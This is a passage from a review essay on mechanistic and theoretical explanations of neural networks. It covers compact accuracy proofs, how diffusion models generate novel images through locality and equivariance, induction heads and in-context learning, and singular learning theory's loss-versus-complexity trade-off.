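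Yip and colleagues prove a limit on this error from the fact that the slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2. The phases and widths of the rectangles then limit the error for every sum at once, so the program doesn't have to try all 3,481 pairs. The resulting limits are between 48 and 70 per cent, more than ten times the actual error. Yip and colleagues count anything below 100 per cent as informative, but this is a low standard because a naive bound already gives 85 per cent. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. Where the layer closely approximated the area, the median limit was 40 per cent, so the explanation roughly halved the naive bound. These limits apply to the error of one layer and do not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

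The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. By studying the layer closely, Yip and colleagues found that each unit also responds weakly at twice its main frequency. This weaker response raises the score of the right answer when two numbers are nearly opposite on the dial, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

Wu and colleagues proved the accuracy of whole networks that combine pairs of permutations of five objects. Their program uses a network's weights to build an idealised version that exactly matches their explanation of how the network works. Because of a symmetry in the idealised network, the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair, so one run is enough to find the lead. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds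 this bound, the real network must be right. The program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs. The symmetry makes the proof short, but Wu and colleagues had to study the circuit to discover that the networks approximately had it.

More than half of the networks got no strong guarantee, although their true accuracy was still about 100 per cent. Many of these networks did not fit the explanation. For example, some lacked units for some of the vector pairs that the circuit needs. The failed proofs thus led Wu and colleagues to gaps in their explanation.

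Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work as the coset account proposes, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions therefore support that account less strongly than they first appeared to.

### Attempts to automate the proofs

Researchers had to design all these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a separate model trained to describe the signals in many layers with one shared list of features. The recipe limits the difference between the real signals and this description layer by layer:

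error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 and every layer added 0.1, the limit would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 1.5 after four.

The researchers tried the approach on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The error limits were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but they were informative within single layers of units. Some of the error arises because several features affect the same unit. Penalising this overlap when training the crosscoder made the description easier to check. Keeping only the strongest feature at each unit then preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

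*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks a related guarantee for image models. Its algorithms find circuits and prove that each one agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Such a proof would support the claim that the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour in that region, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is correct, because a circuit can agree with a model that is wrong.

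### Is proof length a fair measure of understanding?

The length of a proof means little without its accuracy bound, since the shortest valid proof guarantees an accuracy of zero. Length and bound together are a demanding test of an explanation, because whatever it leaves out either lowers the bound or has to be calculated at length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. It adds that informative bounds generally require causal-mechanistic explanations. The results for the task of finding the largest of four numbers partly count against that claim, because a guarantee of 95.3 per cent needed little knowledge of what the trained network had learned.

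Researchers disagree more about what a failed proof means. In the slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross treats failure to shorten a proof as a sign that understanding is lacking. Wu and colleagues, who include Gross, are more cautious. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a useless bound as only weak evidence against one, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may do it badly. For example, a proof based on the coset account guaranteed nothing, even though the account correctly described how individual units respond.

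The more cautious view seems right, because worst-case errors can ruin a proof even if they don't affect the network's answers. Someone who knows that attention gives larger numbers more weight can predict that 20 and 19 will be harder to tell apart than 20 and 5, without being able to rule out an unlucky combination of tiny errors. Gross also asks in the slides whether anyone would want an explanation of such noise. Someone trying to understand the algorithm may not need one, but a guarantee about rare inputs does, unless the noise can be limited in some other way.

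The length of a proof also doesn't include the work of finding it. Gross and colleagues need a table of how far below the largest number the others must be before the program can group them, and computing that table in the obvious way takes longer than checking every sequence. Leaving out this work is reasonable for a measure of understanding, since a good explanation can be easy to check even if it was hard to find. The omission matters much more to a developer who wants to certify a new model, because the developer has to do the search as well.

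## Image diffusion models: new images from locality and symmetry

An image generator has no single right output, but people want its pictures to look as if they came from the training data without being copies. Many current generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. Removing noise does have right answers, so one can test the model's network by adding noise to a new picture and checking how well the network removes it. But a network that did this task perfectly on its training data could only produce copies.

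### Making an image by removing noise

To train the network, a program takes a training image x and adds random noise to every pixel:

z = x + σ · noise

The noise level σ ranges from almost zero to high enough that the image disappears. The network receives the noisy image z and σ, and outputs D, an estimate of the original image x. The loss is the squared difference between D and x.

To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise at a high σ. It asks the network for a guess, moves part of the way towards it and repeats this at a lower noise level:

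z_new = D + (σ_new/σ)(z − D)

Halving the noise level therefore moves the picture halfway to the current guess. Early guesses are blurred averages, and details appear later. In this version of the method, the starting noise determines the final image, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the resulting images pixel by pixel.

### The best denoiser only copies

The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the possible originals, weighted by how probable each one is. With a finite training set, the only possible originals are the training images xᵢ, so the best denoiser is

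D(z) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|z − xᵢ|²/2σ²)

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the training set consists of just two numbers, −1 and 1. The formula then simplifies to D(z) = tanh(z/σ²). Starting from z = 0.6 at a noise level of 2, generation goes like this:

| Noise level σ | Current value z | Best guess D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
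| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

Any positive start ends at 1 and any negative start at −1. The process never produces a new value such as 0.4, even though that might be a reasonable example. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to positive feedback. As the current value gets closer to a training point, that point gets more weight and pulls the value closer still, and the same happens with images.

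Many functions fitted the addition table's training data perfectly, but only one function minimises a diffusion model's training loss, and that function memorises the training images. A diffusion model can therefore make new images only if something stops the network from reaching this optimum, and the network must still produce sensible pictures when it falls short.

### Two constraints that rule out copying

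Kamb and Ganguli propose two constraints, both of which come from convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The first constraint is locality, meaning that the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then work out the best denoiser that satisfies both. For a pixel with the noisy patch z′ around it, the answer is

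D = Σ wₚcₚ, with wₚ proportional to exp(−|z′ − p|²/2σ²)

The sum covers every patch p of that size, from any position in any training image, and cₚ is the patch's central pixel. This is the memorising formula with patches in place of whole images, but each pixel has its own weights, so distant parts of a picture can move towards different training images.

Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of training images. Locality alone would allow a mixture of patches from different images, each in its original position. Together, they allow any patch to appear anywhere. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the area around that pixel. They call the result a patch mosaic.

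Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Every pixel of a generated image is then black or white, and has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. In a 32 × 32 image whose opposite edges join up, there are about 4.9 million ways to arrange such stripes.

### How well the formula predicts trained networks

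Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with two kinds of trained network, using the same starting noise for the formula and the network. Each output pixel can depend on at most 17 × 17 input pixels in the ResNet, but on the whole image in the U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions. The table gives the median r², the share of the variation between pixels that each formula predicts, over 100 images per row.

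| Network and training images | Local formula | Memorising formula |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| ResNet, handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, faces | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula produced three legs from the same noise. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture.

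Changing the constraints also changes the images as expected. The zeros that convolutional networks usually place around an image reveal where its edges are. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead, both the formula and the trained ResNet produced textures rather than recognisable digits. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which extends the account to images made of discrete symbols, notes that the memorising optimum returns once the patch covers the whole image.

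Besides the two constraints, the predictions depend on a patch size for each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli chose by comparing the formula with the trained network. The best size falls from much of the image to 3 × 3 pixels as the noise is removed. Adjusting one number per step cannot by itself produce agreement across thousands of pixels, but an important part of the explanation is missing because the theory gives no way to calculate the patch size in advance.

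The U-Net trained on faces needed a different version of the formula, in which patches keep their original positions. This makes sense because the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place in these pictures, but it means that the network did not satisfy the second constraint.

Attention lets distant parts of an image affect each other directly, so it violates locality. The network with attention often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave only a jumble of patches with a similar layout. Kamb and Ganguli leave the role of attention to future work.

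### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

The U-Net poses a difficulty for any explanation of locality based on architecture, because its design allows the output at each pixel to depend on the whole image. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025) that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images. Their evidence includes the Wiener filter, the best denoiser whose output is a weighted sum of pixels, which has no convolutions but is local in much the same way as trained networks.

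Two pixels are enough to see why. Suppose both have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the noise has variance s. In the best linear guess at one pixel, the other has the weight

ρs / ((1 + s)² − ρ²)

With noise variance s = 1, a neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.28, while a distant pixel with a correlation of 0.1 gets 0.03. If s falls to 0.01, the neighbour's weight drops to 0.04, because the pixel's own observed value is now close to its true value. The statistics of the data could therefore explain why the useful patch shrinks during generation, which Kamb and Ganguli had to measure.

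Lukoianov and colleagues also tested the idea on trained networks. On centred faces, the output at one eye depended on pixels around the other eye. They could also make a network's output depend on distant pixels in any pattern they chose by editing the training images too slightly for anyone to notice. This is strong evidence that the pixels the output depends on would change if the training data changed.

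They found that the Wiener filter predicted trained networks' images better than recent patch-based formulas did. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, repeated the comparison using NCSN++, a standard network that includes attention. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Prediction from | r² | Squared error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising formula | −0.14 | 17.9 |
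| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.66 | 6.1 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.5 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| Patch formula tuned to a trained network | 0.76 | 3.7 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 1.5 |

The scores above 0.9 were for networks without attention, so these results don't contradict them, but they do suggest that a fairly high r² is easy to get. According to the Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, the amount of each feature in a Wiener filter's final image depends only on how much of it was in the starting noise and on a fixed amplification factor. Such a filter can get the broad layout and colours right, but it can't determine whether a shape becomes a horse or a truck. If it reaches 0.72, a similar score for a patch formula is weak evidence that the formula explains how networks produce objects.

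The new comparison also weakens the case for equivariance in networks with attention. Niedoba and colleagues added shifted copies of the training images to a patch formula, which roughly amounts to treating all positions alike. This helped at low noise but could make predictions worse at high noise, where patches are large. Adding mirror images helped at every noise level they tested, perhaps because a mirrored photograph still looks plausible as a whole.

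### Networks that agree without sharing data

If a network uses its training images only to learn what images are like in general, two networks trained on different images should learn the same denoiser. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training pairs of U-Nets on sets of faces with no images in common. With up to 100 images each, both networks reproduced their own training faces. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of their training faces. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the images in either set.

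This is better evidence of generalisation than a low average error on test images, because it shows that the choice of training images hardly affects the result. Two networks could still agree because they share the same bias, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues also studied what that bias is. Around any given input, their denoiser behaves roughly like this:

D(z) = Σ λₖ(z · eₖ)eₖ

The denoiser splits the picture into patterns eₖ and multiplies each by a factor λₖ, which is close to 1 for patterns that stand out from the noise and close to 0 for the rest. The patterns depend on the picture and look like waves that run along outlines and across smooth areas.

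To find out whether these waves came from the faces or the network, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on data for which waves are a poor choice. One set contained pictures of a disc, which varied only in the disc's position and size and in the brightness of the disc and background. Five numbers describe such a picture, so at low noise an ideal denoiser keeps only five patterns. The trained network kept those five but added several waves, and it removed less noise than the ideal denoiser would.

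They also rearranged the pixels of every face in the same scrambled order. This moves the correlations between pixels without changing them, so a Wiener filter would do exactly as well as before, but the networks did much worse. Lukoianov and colleagues are probably right that the data determine which pixels are worth using, but a convolutional network finds those pixels easily only if they are close together. The architecture therefore explains part of the result even when it doesn't force the network to be local.

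*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the finding about waves for convolutional networks, but reports that a transformer design does not seem to produce them. Yet Niedoba and colleagues note that networks with very different designs, including transformers, turn the same noise into similar images. A full explanation of this similarity can't depend on convolutions. It would have to show why the differences in design don't matter, as a minimal model explanation does.

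### Memorisation that comes later with more data

A U-Net can memorise, as the experiments with 100 faces show. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found one reason why it usually doesn't. With enough training images, it learns to generate good new images before it starts to copy. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. A network with four million parameters made good new faces after about 100,000 steps, however many training images it had, and began to copy after roughly 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 images, it therefore generates good faces without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 images, this period lasts until about three million steps.

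This is the opposite order from grokking, in which memorisation comes first. The training time before copying began was proportional to the number of images, even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step. In that setup, all the networks had seen each image equally often after a given number of steps, so networks with fewer images do not copy sooner only because they see each image more often.

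They think the reason is that the memorising optimum is very irregular at low noise, and that networks learn smooth functions first. In the example with two numbers, the slope of the best denoiser halfway between them is 1/σ², which is 1 at a noise level σ of 1 but 100 at 0.1. Bonnaire and colleagues also analysed a simplified network with fixed random features, whose learning speed they could calculate. The network learns one part of its solution in a time that does not depend on the number of training images, but the part that leads to overfitting takes a time proportional to that number.

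A large enough dataset removes the need to stop early, because the network then has too few parameters to memorise it. Kamb and Ganguli's local formula describes what a network does while it stays local, but does not explain why a network that could eventually memorise a smaller dataset has not done so yet. Bonnaire and colleagues' training times help explain this. Their experiments covered only networks with one to 16 million parameters, so they do not establish how long the window is for large commercial models.

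### What a circuit could still explain

Kamb and Ganguli call their theory "mechanistically interpretable", and *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a related patch-based account as a "training-free mechanism". Neither describes a circuit in the sense used for the addition network. Kamb and Ganguli derive their theory from two constraints, and they contrast this approach with detailed study of trained networks' inner workings. Kadkhodaie and colleagues and Lukoianov and colleagues measured how outputs respond to inputs, which doesn't identify the internal components either.

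The formula can't be a literal description of those components. For CIFAR-10, it compares each noisy patch with about 51 million others, taken from 50,000 images at 1,024 positions each. The ResNet it predicts so well has only about 3.5 million weights in its main layers, too few to store those patches. The network must approximate the weighted average more compactly, but the formula doesn't show how. It also can't predict the effect of ablating a particular filter.

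That gap matters less for explaining why the images are new, because any network whose output is close to the formula's will combine patches from different training images, whatever its filters do. Identifying a circuit would answer the constitutive question of how convolutional networks compute the denoiser, but would probably add little to the explanation of why they don't copy training images.

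The formulas explain less about networks with attention. In the comparison by Niedoba and colleagues, a second trained network predicted the images with an r² of 0.93, while the best formula reached 0.76. Random variation between networks can't account for the difference, since two networks agree on it. The difference probably includes much of what makes a picture show a recognisable object. Kamb and Ganguli describe attention as carving objects out of a mosaic, which could be tested by experiment. If particular attention heads do the carving, ablating them should turn the object back into something close to the mosaic that the local formula predicts.

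## In-context learning: a circuit, the data and a trade-off

Attention heads also make up the best-known circuit in language models, which helps to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt with no change to the model's weights. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late". In-context learning can extend to tasks that were not in the training data, whereas the addition network only had to generalise to new pairs of numbers within the same task.

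Some researchers measure in-context learning by few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Others measure how much better a model predicts the later words of a text than the earlier ones. The two measures can give different results.

### Copying what came next

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "The Dursleys" several times, and a model may split this into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads that can complete the name when it comes up again:

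1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came just before.
2. When the text reaches "urs" again, an induction head in a later layer compares this token with the information at all earlier positions. The position of "leys" matches, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

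This circuit generalises because it works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It normally needs two layers because the induction head uses information that the previous-token head has already moved.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and compared the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after the models had read between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At a difference of 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, while one-layer models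 formed none and their loss difference grew little.

The models also began to make the mistakes expected from this circuit. They became better at predicting "leys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

Induction heads and in-context learning may develop at the same time because of a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest, for example, that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make many other circuits possible. They therefore changed the architecture so that an attention head could compare the current token with a mixture of each earlier token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small models with only attention layers,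 ablating the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and called the evidence there mainly correlational.

### Which heads matter for a new task

Later work narrowed the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about the task in the prompt. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

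Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads for induction and the top 2 per cent for function vectors did not overlap. But the leading heads of each type usually also scored highly on the other measure, so ablating induction heads could also remove some function-vector heads. The researchers therefore ablated induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

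Induction heads mattered more for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, at least in models with more than 345 million parameters, but their advantage shrank as models grew. The original ablation results may therefore hold for predicting later tokens in small models without showing how larger models learn a task from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at how the heads developed in seven of the models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, so these heads may be an early step towards function-vector heads. Preventing induction heads from forming would test this directly, but Yin and Steinhardt leave that to future work.

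A list of heads does not explain why training produces them. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticise most circuit research for leaving out that question.

### Data that favour learning from the prompt

Ordinary language-model training isn't designed to teach in-context learning, so the cause may lie in the training text. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of about 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by one for the transformer to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either store the labels in its weights or copy the right one from the sequence.

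To measure in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used two characters that the network had never seen and randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1, so stored labels could not help. They also tested the network on familiar characters that were not among the eight examples, so it could label them only from its weights.

In-context learning became stronger when the same character appeared several times within a sequence, as a rare name does within a news story. It also required many different characters, each infrequent. Giving a character several possible labels, or varying its images more, strengthened in-context learning further. Most of these changes weakened the networks' ability to label characters from information stored in their weights. Networks did well at both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural language.

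These are good tests of counterfactual dependence, but the data cannot be the whole explanation. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward, failed to learn in context when trained on the same data with the same number of parameters.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained networks for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared and then gradually disappeared as the networks came to rely on labels stored in their weights, even though every training sequence contained the answer. The training loss continued to fall, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the change.

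This order is the reverse of grokking and matches diffusion models, where generalisation comes before memorisation. In Singh and colleagues' runs, a penalty on large weights prevented the fading, as long as the penalty was not too strong. They infer that in-context learning requires a smaller weight norm. In-context learning also faded more slowly in wider networks, which suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the network.

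*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the strategies can help each other develop as well as compete, and that the lasting strategy combines stored labels with information from the prompt. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they point out that ordinary text has many rare words, which should delay any fading of in-context learning.

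### Stored tasks or a general method

With a simpler task, we can write down exactly what each strategy would predict. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y, which is the weighted sum of the eight numbers in x plus noise. The transformer has to predict y for a new x.

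If training used only M different tasks, the lowest possible training loss comes from a memorising predictor, which averages the stored tasks according to how well each fits the prompt:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(squared errors of task i)/2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The formula has the same form as the denoiser that copies training images. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which uses only the prompt:

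ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, σ² is 0.25, and training contained only two tasks, multiplying by −1 and multiplying by 2. A prompt gives one example of a new task, multiplying by 1, in which the input 1 has the output 1. The memorising predictor estimates the multiplier as 1.99, because 2 fits the example better than −1. Ridge regression estimates 0.80, because it starts from zero and moves towards the evidence. After ten such examples, ridge regression gives 0.98 and the memorising predictor gives 2.00. More examples don't help the memorising predictor, because multiplying by 1 was not one of its training tasks.

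Raventós and colleagues' transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on up to about 64 tasks. With more training tasks, they began to outperform it on new tasks. Training on more data from the same tasks brought the transformers closer to the memorising predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and extra layers or wider embeddings raised it.

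Above the threshold number of tasks, the transformers generalised by using a method whose training loss was slightly higher than the lowest possible. The number of tasks explains when this happens, but not why training would favour such a method.

### When the more complex solution wins

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a reason. It describes Bayesian learning, which considers all possible weights and gives each setting a probability according to how well it explains the data. The probability of a region of weights around some solution is proportional to e⁻ᶠ, where F is the region's free energy. For n samples,

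F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss and λ is its effective complexity. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, quadrupling the data halves the range of values each parameter can take without spoiling the fit. The fraction of all settings that fit therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2). Its negative logarithm grows as (d/2) log n, so λ is d/2. In a neural network, one can often change some weights without changing the output. For example, the weights into a unit make no difference if the weights out of it are zero. More settings therefore fit, so λ can be much smaller than half the number of parameters.

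Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.005 and a λ of 60.

| Samples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 419 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 603 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 1,191 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,138 | 5,829 |

They are equal when 0.005n = 50 log n, or at about 117,000 samples. Above that number, the complex solution becomes more probable than the simple one, because its advantage in loss grows in proportion to n while the penalty for its complexity grows only with log n. The odds shift sharply, from about 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution 1,000 samples before the crossover to about 100 to 1 against it 1,000 samples after.

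Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights, and the formula does not guarantee that this path visits the most probable region at each stage. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introductory essay on the theory, describes this gap as the biggest source of doubt. The formula also leaves out smaller terms that can matter when n is small.

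### Testing the theory on transformers

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to the regression task in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Ridge regression should be simpler than the memorising predictor once there are many tasks to store, but the memorising predictor should always have the lower training loss. A transformer trained on an intermediate number of tasks should therefore approach ridge regression first and move away from it later.

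When their two-layer transformers were trained on between 16 and 128 tasks, loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. With very few tasks, the networks went straight to memorising, and with 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated λ by slightly disturbing a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss increased. A small increase means many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, so λ is small. In the networks that memorised their training tasks, λ rose with the number of tasks, as expected. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary approach to ridge regression first appeared. However, λ stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because those networks only approximated the memorising predictor.

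This supports the trade-off only qualitatively. The theory implies that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually, but with many tasks this never happened during training. The two-term formula also cannot explain grokking when both solutions fit the data equally well, because it would favour the simpler one from the start. Carroll and colleagues suggest the smaller terms might account for such cases.

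Researchers have also used λ to look for structure they haven't yet identified. Carroll and colleagues report that Hoogland and colleagues showed in 2024 that the theory can help detect when induction circuits form in small language models. This work is part of developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability as one of six main orientations in their field.

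### Predicting behaviour without the weights

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. They borrowed a method from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under limited resources. Their equation treats a transformer's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

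γN^(1−α) · ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants α, β and γ to some of the transformers' outputs, then predicted the rest without using the networks' weights.

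They tested the equation on regression, on labelling items, and on guessing the next ball drawn from an urn after seeing earlier draws. For regression, the predictions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' outputs on average. For labelling, the average agreement was 0.92, and for the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. An equation with three constants could not match the transformers this closely across many stages of training and numbers of tasks unless its form were roughly right.

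Setting the odds to even gives the time at which memorising takes over:

N = ((K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2 / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays the switch because it makes the memorising predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the numerator and halving ΔL would make the delay 16 times as long. As predicted, the delay grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measured delays departed from the curve.

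This suggests that the threshold Raventós and colleagues found may only reflect a very long delay before transformers memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in the urn task, even transformers trained on many tasks moved slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues had found similar learning curves for smaller transformers in runs of 500,000 and two million steps, which favours a real threshold. But if the delay grows as fast as the equation implies, four times as much training might still be too little to show the switch to memorising.

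The two groups also disagree about whether this generalisation is Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be optimal for a learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors. A suitable starting preference can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the main support for their reply is that the same preference predicts behaviour across many training conditions.

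### Does the trade-off explain the circuit?

Wurgaft and colleagues' equation gives the same prediction for any network that mixes the two predictors in the same way, whatever circuits compute them, because it has no terms for attention heads or layers. It can therefore help explain why a transformer capable of both strategies changes from one to the other, but not how it performs ridge regression or why it forms induction heads.

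This account does not explain why architecture matters. A one-layer transformer learned in context only after Olsson and colleagues changed how its attention worked, and recurrent networks failed on data from which transformers succeeded. A strategy's length as a compressed computer program is the same in all these cases, so it cannot explain the differences. The equation can allow for architecture only through its fitted constants. In wider transformers, β was smaller, meaning that complexity counted for less and the networks memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues found this by fitting β at each width rather than deriving it from the architecture.

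The λ of singular learning theory is more closely tied to the circuit, because it depends on how a particular architecture implements a strategy. A change that makes induction easier to implement might lower λ for the solution that uses it, which would help explain why induction heads then form earlier. But λ is a single number for a whole region of weights, so it may show that something has formed without identifying the heads involved or what they copy.

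Both accounts also depend on knowing the rival strategies in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues consider only two, and they test their predictions on tasks from training rather than new ones. Researchers can write down the memorising predictor and ridge regression for regression tasks, but nobody has a list of the tasks in ordinary text, so there is no memorising predictor to compare with the answers of a language model trained on it.

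## How the two kinds of explanation compare

The table compares the accounts from all seven cases using the five tests set out earlier: counterfactual dependence, direction from cause to effect, fit to the actual network, stability across networks, and new predictions. "Partly" means the evidence is indirect or covers only some networks.

| Case and account | Question it answers | Dependence | Direction | Actual network | Stability | New predictions |
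|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bounds: compressed size | Neither; it certifies a low error | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Double descent: regression algebra | Etiological: why test error peaks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Addition: the circuit | Constitutive: how the network adds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Addition: symmetry and margin | Partly etiological: why the features are waves | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
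| Grokking: output scale, circuit efficiency and others | Etiological: why generalisation comes late | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Compact proofs from a circuit | Constitutive: how accurate the network must be | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Diffusion: locality and symmetry | Constitutive: why the finished network's images are new | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| In-context learning: induction heads | Constitutive: how the network copies from the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
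| In-context learning: loss against complexity | Etiological: why one strategy replaces another | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

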